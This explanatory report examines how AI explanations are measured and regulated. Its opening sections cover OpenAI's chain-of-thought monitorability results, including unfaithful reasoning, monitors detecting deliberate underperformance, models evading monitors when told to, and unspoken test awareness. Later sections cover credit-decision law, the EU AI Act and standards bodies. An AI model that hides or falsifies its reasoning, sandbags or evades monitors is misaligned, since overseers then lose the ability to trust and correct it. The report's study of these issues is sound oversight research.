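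In spring 2026, GPT-5.5's scores were on average comparable to those of OpenAI's other GPT-5 models, but they had got worse on two of the medical tests, and OpenAI investigated why. In one test, the monitor tended to mistake a diagnosis the model had merely considered for the one it had chosen. In the other, the model often considered in its reasoning that the patient's guess might be a trap, and did not visibly rely on it. Yet the model was more likely to choose a diagnosis when the patient had suggested it, so OpenAI concluded that the model's reasoning had become less faithful in this test. The result resembles the religion effect that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions, but in this case a company found the fault in its own model and published it.

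OpenAI also stopped using two of its tests, one for scheming and one involving memory, until it could improve how it graded them. It disclosed this and gave plausible reasons. A regulator might have taken years to withdraw a faulty test. But the average score now covers a different set of tests, which makes it harder to compare with earlier averages. In the card's discussion of monitorability, OpenAI does not give a score below which it would hold back a model.

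### What did OpenAI release in April 2026?

In April 2026 OpenAI published most of the datasets behind these tests, the code that calculates g-mean², and an example of how to run an evaluation. It left out tests that use private or restricted data, and it does not maintain the example. It also added monitorability results to the system cards of four older models so readers could follow the trend. Other developers can now measure their own models in the same way, as Guan and colleagues hoped they would, and researchers can check the questions and calculations for faults.

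The release included a correction. OpenAI had originally kept every question on which the hint seemed to have any effect. But even when a hint has no real effect, about half the questions will appear to show one by chance. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of each set of 30 runs to decide whether the effect is large enough to count (at least 1.96 times its standard error), and the other 12 to score the monitor. Because the two groups of runs are separate, a chance result in the first cannot inflate the score in the second.

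Before the correction, OpenAI's test of whether a monitor can tell that a model is deliberately underperforming seemed to show scores falling during a long training run. With the new filter, fewer than 10% of the questions remained usable in the later stages, so OpenAI now treats those results as too unreliable to report. Its researchers also read samples by hand and found that many of the wrong answers there did not look deliberate. The statistical argument is sound, but OpenAI changed its own test in a way that removed a decline from its results. Outsiders have good reason to accept the change mainly because the company published its reasoning and code.

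To check the scores OpenAI reports for its own models, outsiders need the models' raw chains of thought as well as the release. Companies share raw chains of thought with outside evaluators voluntarily. Apollo Research regards access to them as part of the minimum that evaluators should get.

The idea of reporting monitorability did not come from OpenAI alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper with authors from across the field, warned that developers might lose the ability to monitor written reasoning and urged them to consider how their decisions affect it. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the paper also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that an EU code of practice turns such a report into a filing with the EU's AI Office. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and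 an author of both the position paper and the April release, helped to propose a norm that his company now applies to itself.

OpenAI promised to keep reporting these results for its future frontier reasoning models, but only as long as monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy. If the company stopped relying on the models' written reasoning because it had become uninformative, the promise would no longer apply.

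### What happens when the reasoning becomes less informative?

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. A model that cannot do this probably cannot disguise its reasoning from a monitor either, so disguised reasoning seemed fairly unlikely at the time. GPT-5.5 later followed such instructions in only 0.2% of chains that were 50,000 characters long, compared with 0.3% and 0.5% for two earlier models.

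By September, OpenAI had reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with previous models, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI added in its safety overview that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly tests in which researchers told the model to evade them. It had found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

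Astra is a useful test of self-regulation. OpenAI's measure detected a decline, and the company published that result alongside a major product and began supplying the model to selected customers. That may have been right, given the other results, but the measure warned readers without stopping the release.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) examined what makes a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, easier or harder to monitor. It used two indirect signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that are better at predicting text before further training can do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts)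 and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both signs imperfect, but based on the two together, they expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

This makes the conflict of interest more serious. The study links the loss of monitorability to some of the same things that make models more capable. A company might therefore have to accept a weaker product to preserve a readable chain of thought, and the company itself would decide whether the explanation was worth it.

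Evidence that monitorability is declining no longer comes only from developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026), published in December, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. *Technical primer* (UK AISI, 2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

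### Is it enough for companies to disclose what they do?

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the main argument for letting companies choose their own methods. He argues that current methods are too immature for governments to mandate particular tests, because nobody yet knows what the law should require. He still thinks it is unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how very powerful AI systems work, and he wants companies, academics and governments to put much more effort into finding out. His long-term aim is something like a brain scan for AI, which could reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power before a model's release.

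Dario Amodei proposes that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and everyone could see which ones behave more responsibly. Amodei hopes this would lead to a "race to the top". His company, Anthropic, is strong in interpretability and would probably do well in such a race, though that does not make his argument wrong.

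Events since 2025 support much of it. A rule written that year could hardly have required the tool that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview, because the company did not announce the tool until May 2026. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have also published findings that make their own models look harder to trust. The UK AISI is similarly cautious about mandates. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, explains that UK AISI does not seek to impose requirements on developers but wants to help develop best practice, which could later inform formal standards.

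The main objection to disclosure is that the company still chooses what it measures and which results it reports. OpenAI explains its statistical filters in detail but has been far less open about its training data and computing power. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, an outside assessment that draws on the system card for the o3 and o4-mini models, gives the company one point across its first 29 indicators, which cover these two subjects. OpenAI earned that point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out.

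Companies also decide which models get a report. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without public safety tests and that the accompanying system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. A commenter replied that the Pro version appears to be the same underlying model with software that generates several lines of reasoning and picks the best, so the existing tests would already cover it. OpenAI had given this explanation for an earlier Pro model but, according to the commenter, not explicitly for later ones. The post describes catastrophic harm from GPT-5.4 Pro as highly unlikely, so the dispute is mostly about whether a company can leave readers to guess which tests apply.

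A race to the top also requires that people can tell who is ahead. Anthropic's 6.5% is the share of test turns in which a tool detected something that the model did not mention, while g-mean² measures how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour. Nobody can tell from these two numbers which company's models are easier to understand. OpenAI has released its tests, so other developers could use them to produce comparable results, but they do not have to.

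Sometimes we already know which measurement is missing. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants every leading AI company to publish how its models' ability to predict text relates to the length of the tasks they can do without written reasoning. OpenAI has published this. A government could require the others to do the same without telling any company how to build or explain its models, but the government would be deciding part of what companies measure.

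## What explanations does the law require?

For about fifty years, governments have told companies what to explain, but mostly for decisions about individuals. Very little law gives anyone a right to know how a general-purpose model works. The existing duties apply to different organisations and require different things, and several of the newer ones have not taken effect yet.

| Law | Who owes what to whom | Status in December 2026 |
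|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Lenders owe refused applicants the specific reasons | In force |
| Colorado's amended AI law | Banks owe customers notice that they used AI, and the data behind a refusal | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations that make automated decisions owe the people affected information about the logic | In force |
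| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Developers of high-risk systems owe the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the output | Starts 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations that use high-risk systems owe the people affected an explanation of the system's role | Formally in force, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |
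| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies owe the people affected an explanation of the main criteria, where feasible | In force, with a grace period for fines |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments owe the public an explanation of decisions | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers owe the public safety disclosures | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers owe the public safety disclosures | Starts 1 January 2027 |

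### Reasons for a refused loan

American credit law is the most exact of these. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976, Congress added race, religion and other grounds, along with applicants' right to know why a lender refused them credit. Under the Act's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, a statement of reasons counts only if it gives the specific reasons. People also have this right when a lender cancels their credit or changes its terms.

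Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the CFPB-administered Regulation B, a bank has 30 days from receiving Alice's completed application to tell her its decision. It can give its reasons then or tell her that she may ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, it has another 30 days to answer. The bank cannot just tell her that she failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal policies. Lenders that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give their reasons orally, and business applicants with revenues above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask.

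Under the CFPB's official commentary, the reasons a lender gives must reflect how it made the decision. If a scoring system refused Alice, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If a bank employee refused her after reading the file, they must come from what the employee reviewed. If her score fell in a grey area and an employee then turned her down, the lender must give reasons from both stages. The lender must name a factor even when the applicant cannot see its relevance. The CFPB gives "age of automobile" as an example.

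When a lender relies on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires it to identify the company that supplied the report, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose that score and usually up to four factors that lowered it. Listing these factors does not replace giving the reasons for the refusal. If a bank refuses Alice because her report shows unpaid debts, it has to tell her about the debts, since knowing only that the bank consulted a report would not help her much.

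### One refusal, two main reasons

All this sounds strict, but a lender can comply in different ways and reach different answers. Suppose a lender uses this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 22:

score = 2 × income + savings

Income and savings are each measured on a simple scale. An applicant with income 4 and savings 2 scores 10, so the lender refuses her. To find the main reason for the refusal, the lender compares her with other people and works out how many points she lost on each factor.

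| Compared with | Their income and savings | Points lost on income | Points lost on savings | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | 6 and 8 | 2 × (6 − 4) = 4 | 8 − 2 = 6 | Savings |
| Applicants who just passed | 8 and 7 | 2 × (8 − 4) = 8 | 7 − 2 = 5 | Income |

The applicant, the formula and the decision are the same in both rows. The official commentary explicitly allows both comparisons, and any other method that produces results substantially similar to either. So the lender can truthfully tell her either that the main problem was her savings or that it was her income.

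With only two factors, the lender could list both. A real scoring system may have twenty, and a letter has room for only a few, so the choice of comparison can determine which factors the applicant never hears about. The commentary forbids lenders to omit a principal reason, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a factor can be a principal reason under one comparison and not under the other.

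The comparison with people who just passed is probably more useful to someone who wants to apply again. The average applicant in this example scores only 20, so the lender would still refuse the woman if she raised her income and savings to the average. The commentary does not require the lender to use the more useful comparison or to tell her which one it used. The regulator requires reasons, but the lender's technical choice of comparison can determine what they are.

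Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points. A neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so a lender that uses one needs a post hoc method to divide the score among the factors. These methods often disagree, and the lender must choose one.

### What happened to the CFPB's guidance on AI?

In *Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they could not excuse a missing or vague reason by saying their model was too complicated to understand. It added in an endnote that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders that rely on them must be able to validate their accuracy, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". On a strict reading, a lender could not use a model whose explanations nobody could check, however well it predicted defaults.

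In that endnote, the CFPB asked for something close to a test of faithfulness. But it didn't specify how to validate an explanation or how accurate one had to be, so lenders would still have chosen the test.

In September 2023 the CFPB followed with Circular 2023-03, which warned lenders about the checklist of common reasons in the sample forms that many of them use for refusal letters. Lenders could not tick the nearest reason if it was inaccurate. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not meet the legal requirement, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted a low income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or the goods.

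CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), counts 67 guidance documents that the CFPB withdrew that day. According to the notice, as quoted in Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", and the CFPB planned to keep reviewing the documents.

Withdrawing the circulars had a limited legal effect, because they were statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements of their own, and both the Act and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons. The rule against simply choosing the closest reason on a form never depended on the circular, since it comes from Regulation B's own appendix. The demand that lenders validate post hoc explanations is easier to challenge, because the regulation has no equally direct wording about them. A lawyer can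 still argue that a reason cannot "accurately describe" what a model scored if nobody has checked it, but the bank's lawyer can now reply that the regulator has abandoned its own interpretation. NCLC advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents.

The CFPB may have partly restored its earlier guidance. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new Circular 2026-03, dated 5 May 2026, with much the same message as the 2022 circular. The CFPB's own announcements do not mention it, so lenders and applicants would be unwise to rely on it.

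Guidance is less likely than a law to fall behind the science, but it is also less permanent. The CFPB could adapt its guidance to new kinds of models without rewriting Regulation B, and could withdraw it just as easily three years later.

### Who enforces American credit law?

Many bodies share enforcement. The CFPB has the main responsibility for consumer finance law, but the banking regulators have exclusive authority over banks with $10 billion or less in assets. The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general also enforce parts of that law. Refused applicants can sue lenders under ECOA, which matters more when federal agencies enforce the law less actively.

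Some federal supervisors are still paying attention to AI. PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The Federal Reserve had also warned that rent and employment records could act as proxies for characteristics that lenders are not allowed to consider, such as race.

Meanwhile, the CFPB's amendments to Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July 2026, have made that kind of discrimination harder to challenge. None of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* affects the duty to give reasons, but one removes disparate impact, the principle that a lender could break the law, even unintentionally, through a neutral-looking rule that put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant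 Changes to Regulation B* (2026) adds that the CFPB had already stopped using the principle in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

Suppose a bank's model relies on rental records and, as a result, refuses far more applicants of one race. "Rental history" would be a true reason for a refusal and could satisfy the duty to explain. The unequal results could also have been the start of a case against the bank under the old rule, but they are not enough by themselves under the new one. An accurate letter may therefore be all that federal credit law requires.

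Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 2027 Colorado will require banks to disclose clearly when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. Banks will also have to show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and provide a way to correct mistakes. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the state's Department of Law has adopted rules that also cover debt collection and the management of existing loans.

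If Alice could see all the data the model used, she might find a clerical error in an entry that her letter did not mention. But a model can use hundreds of data points, and she would still need the reasons to know which ones mattered. Colorado's duty therefore works best alongside the federal one, and a bank there will have to meet both.

### What did the EU's highest court decide?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. If the organisation used the data to make a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation does not define "meaningful", and almost seven years passed before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what an organisation must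 provide.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal made little sense to her. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and a court eventually found that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information or adequately explain why it could not.

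CK had won, but it was unclear what the agency had to do in practice, so in February 2022 the Viennese court responsible for enforcing the decision asked the CJEU. The CJEU answered three years later, on 27 February 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, usually known as the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case.

The agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to produce her credit profile. According to datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the Court required the explanation to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A complex formula, an algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough by itself, because most people could not understand it. The word "actually" excludes a general brochure about credit scoring and arguably a plausible explanation that is not faithful to the model.

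The Court also suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual. The woman in the worked example could learn that she would have passed with an income of 10 instead of 4, or with savings of 14 instead of 2. Unlike the American reasons, these figures do not depend on whom the lender compares her with. The lender can still choose which combination to report, because an income of 7 with savings of 8 would also have reached 22. An applicant may find that combination much more realistic than the other two.

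European and American law place the duty to explain on different organisations. ECOA requires the lender to explain the refusal, even if it bought its scoring model from someone else. In the Austrian case, the duty fell on the agency that calculated the score. That follows from a 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in which the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. This makes sense because the agency knows how the score works, but customers may first have to find out that the agency exists.

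The European right is also limited to fully automated decisions, so a bank whose staff genuinely review each refusal may not owe this information, however much they rely on the score. American applicants get reasons whether a machine, an employee or both made the decision.

### Can a company keep its algorithm secret?

Dun & Bradstreet Austria argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide in advance that secrecy prevails. Each case requires weighing the customer's right to know against the company's interest in secrecy.

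The company must give the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or the court, which then strikes that balance and decides how much the customer may see. Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"* describes this as a new right for courts and authorities to obtain protected information. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* calls the process in camera, which means the court examines the material in private.

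This part of the ruling may matter more than the definition of "meaningful". CK could not have checked whether the agency's explanation was true, because she had no access to the model. A judge who can see the formula can compare it with what the agency told CK. But the ruling does not give the judge any technical staff, and a judge may not be able to do much with a neural network that has millions of weights. Courts can appoint experts, which helps but takes time.

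National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also go to court, but CK's case shows that this can take years, even when the dispute is over an inexpensive contract.

### What will the AI Act add?

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, divides responsibility for explanations between developers and the organisations that use their systems. Its two main provisions on explanation apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes systems used for credit scoring, hiring, exam grading and decisions about public benefits.

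Article 13 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use it properly. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain the output. If Alice's bank bought its scoring model, Article 13 would require the seller to help the bank understand it, but not to explain it to Alice. The article's wording is broad, and technical standards are supposed to make it more precise.

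Article 86 gives Alice her own right to an explanation. If a bank bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and she believes the decision significantly harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so the right would close part of the gap in the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

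The EU planned to apply these rules from 2 August 2026, but it amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its formal starting date did not change. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk now start later, so on the most natural reading nobody can make much use of Article 86 before December 2027. Some people may have to wait longer, because the Act generally covers a high-risk system already on the market before the rules start only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that leaves its old scoring model alone could therefore avoid both duties.

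National market surveillance authorities will enforce Article 13 of the AI Act, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act sets no EU-wide fine for a bank that ignores a request for an explanation under Article 86, and leaves penalties to national law. For now, European applicants' right to an explanation comes mainly from the GDPR.

### South Korea and Canada

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a result. Companies that provide high-impact AI, which includes loan screening, must have a plan for explaining its results and giving an overview of its training data.

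The Korean duties apply only as far as an explanation is technically feasible. The CFPB took almost the opposite position in 2022, when it refused to accept complexity as an excuse. A Korean lender with an opaque model can argue that it has explained as much as anyone could. The limit is realistic, given how little researchers can verify about large models, but a company may have to explain less if it chooses a model that is harder to explain. The science ministry can order a company to correct a breach, and can fine it up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, if it ignores the order. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

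Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is narrower because it binds federal departments, not private companies. It could help someone whose visa or benefit application went through an automated system, but it would not help Alice with her bank. The department must give a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached the decision, including the system's role and the main factors behind the result.

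The directive also requires departments to have experts review many of their systems before use. Each department rates its system from I to IV by the harm it could do. Level I needs no review, levels II and III need at least one reviewer, and level IV needs two. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary. None of the other laws in the table requires such a review. It gives the public an opinion from someone who has examined the system, which Alice's letter cannot provide.

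The independence of that opinion can vary a good deal, because the reviewer can be a university researcher, an official from another government institution, or a contractor the department pays. The department also rates its own system, and a lower rating means less review. The Treasury Board, which issued the directive, oversees compliance through the government's ordinary management rules, without fines.

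### Do frontier developers have to explain their models?

Laws that target the most capable general-purpose models have different requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. With each new model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

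New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from large developers starting in January. It gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits from 2028.

None of these laws requires a company to explain how its model reaches its outputs. Anthropic did not have to measure unspoken test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview under SB 53, and OpenAI did not have to calculate g-mean². A developer could comply by publishing a system card that reported only what its model did in safety tests, without examining whether the model had recognised that it was being tested.

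SB 53 affects explanations indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework promised to inspect a model's activations before release, California could fine it for skipping the inspection. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company might break that rule if it knew its model behaved well mainly because the model recognised the tests, but still presented the results as proof of safety. But both provisions depend on what the company has chosen to promise or find out, so a company that promises no interpretability work and does none has nothing to breach.

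A defensible reason for the difference is that a lender with a simple scoring model can calculate why it refused Alice, but nobody can yet give a complete and verified account of why a large language model refused to buy uranium. If legislators demanded such an account, companies would either fail to comply or produce a plausible text that nobody could check. Legislators could still require narrower disclosures that companies have shown they can make, such as how often a model recognises a test without saying so and how the company measured this. As of December 2026, neither California nor New York requires this disclosure.

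## Who writes the technical detail that laws leave out?

A legal requirement for "clear and meaningful" explanations is too general for an engineer to build from. Legislators usually leave the technical detail to standards bodies, mostly private organisations whose experts draft technical documents and agree on them by consensus. In the EU such a document can have legal effect, so its drafters decide part of what a company has to explain.

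### How the EU turns a duty into a specification

Suppose a company sells Alice's bank its scoring model. Under the AI Act, the seller must help the bank interpret the model's output. The detail should come from a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the EU's executive has requested to support a law. The European Commission, which is that executive, described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

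1. The Commission sends a request that lists the legal requirements the standards should cover. It sent its first request on AI in 2023, before the Act had passed, and an amended one in 2025.
2. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, draft the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. Seven Commission officials follow the work and give advice, but they do not draft or vote.
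3. Anyone may comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry. The national bodies then vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
4. The Commission compares the standard with the law. Its checklist asks, among other things, for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that other people can reproduce.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

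The last step matters most, because it shifts the burden of proof. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities must then show that a company following the standard does not comply with the law. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to show compliance itself. If the standard required the seller only to list the model's inputs, a regulator would have a hard time demanding proof that the model's explanations were faithful. The European Parliament and national governments can object to a standard after publication, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

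The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including transparency, human oversight and record keeping. All ten concern high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring. General-purpose models have a separate voluntary code, so these standards would not have covered the uranium test.

### Why is the transparency standard late?

The transparency standard has no public draft yet. DIN, the German standards body, schedules one for January 2027 in its project record, *AI trustworthiness framework*. The rules that the standard supports start to apply to lenders on 2 December 2027, which leaves about eleven months for comments, revisions, the vote and the Commission's review. Companies may have to design their systems before they know what the standard requires.

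Related standards are further along. The draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026, and the enquiry on human oversight closed on 7 October, according to DIN. CEN and CENELEC adopted a quality management standard on 12 July, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) reports.

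The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC set a new target of late 2026 and asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They called the decision exceptional, since a small group is faster but less inclusive. The transparency standard will miss the new target too.

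Some of the delay came from a dispute over whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Large technology companies wanted Europe to use it for quality management, but it deals with risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and rights. A company using the international definition could have weighed harm to applicants against its own profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line to see what it could keep. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, puts the resulting delay at more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected, without offering proof, that the companies wanted the delay.

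About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and the way the standards fitted together.

AI explanations are also unusually hard to standardise. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire, which a laboratory can test by burning the toy. Nobody has an equally simple test of whether an explanation is true. The Commission wants reproducible tests, but researchers' tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. The drafters may therefore fall back on procedures, such as requiring a company to document its explanation method. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to focus on process, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

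### Could a company fail the standards that already exist?

Three existing documents deal directly with explanation or transparency, and it is surprisingly difficult to fail any of them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also known as NIST IR 8312, in 2021. Under its principles, a system should:

- give evidence or reasons for its outputs
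- make them understandable to the people they are meant for
- make sure they correctly reflect how it produced the output
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

NIST illustrates the last principle with a program that identifies birds. If someone gives it a picture of an apple, the program should report that it found no bird instead of naming the closest species.

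The third principle requires explanations to be faithful. The language model that turned down a loan applicant over an unchanged debt-to-income ratio would satisfy the first two principles but violate the third. But following the principles is voluntary, and NIST sets no pass mark and prescribes no test. Nobody is responsible for checking whether a company violates them.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from an international association of engineers, is more concrete. It defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from 0 to 5, separately for groups such as users, accident investigators and safety certifiers. For users, level 1 requires little more than a good manual. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it just did something and get a brief, immediate answer. At level 4, the user can also ask what the system would do in a given situation, and at level 5 the system adapts its explanations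 to the user's needs.

A company could fail to meet this standard. If a hospital orders a robot with level 3 transparency and the robot cannot answer the question, the supplier has not met the order. But the hospital has to choose the level, because the standard does not prescribe one for each kind of product. The levels are also a better test of whether an explanation function exists than of whether its answers are true. The standard's definition of transparency requires honest information, but a chatbot that gave a fluent and false reason could look like a level 3 system to anyone who only tried the function.

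ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025 by the two main international standards organisations, describes methods of explanation and which purposes they suit at each stage of a system's life. It is a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is not ready for a full international standard. It would help the bank's engineers choose a method, but it is guidance and sets no requirements for the bank to meet.

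### What have financial supervisors proposed?

Banks also answer to financial supervisors, who already have rules on how a bank must document, test and monitor its models. In their 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that few of these rules explicitly mention explainability. Many of the rules are still hard to follow if nobody can explain the model, a problem that post hoc explanation methods only partly solve.

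The paper proposes that supervisors let a bank use a complex model it cannot fully explain if the model performs better and the bank adds safeguards, such as closer monitoring and human oversight. This is much more permissive than the strict reading of the CFPB's 2022 guidance.

For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses, the paper suggests restricting their use to certain kinds of risk or applying an output floor. Suppose the standard formula requires €100 million and the bank's own model only €60 million. With a floor of 70% of the standard amount, the bank would have to hold €70 million. The floor limits the damage a model can do even if nobody understands it. This is a sensible way to protect depositors, but it doesn't help Alice.

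### Who sits on the drafting committees?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names or employers of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to take part.

| Where they worked | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
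| Other or not specified | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each. The list is incomplete, and the group could not confirm everyone on it. The Commission cited more than 200 experts at the time, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports over 300.

The European Commission cites a different result, from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be right if the questionnaire treated consultants as independents, since 89 people, or 62%, remain in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample without the 54 company employees. But consultants may have technology companies as clients, and do not have to declare publicly whose interests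 they represent. Outsiders cannot check how the questionnaire classified consultants, because its results are on a platform that requires a login.

The number of participants also doesn't show who has voting power. National delegations vote on drafts, and a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions turned out to "all have the same line manager". On the Dutch national committee, 30 of 52 members came from industry. Groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment have seats and EU funding, but no vote. They still have some influence, and the small-business group, for example, leads the working group on risk and quality management.

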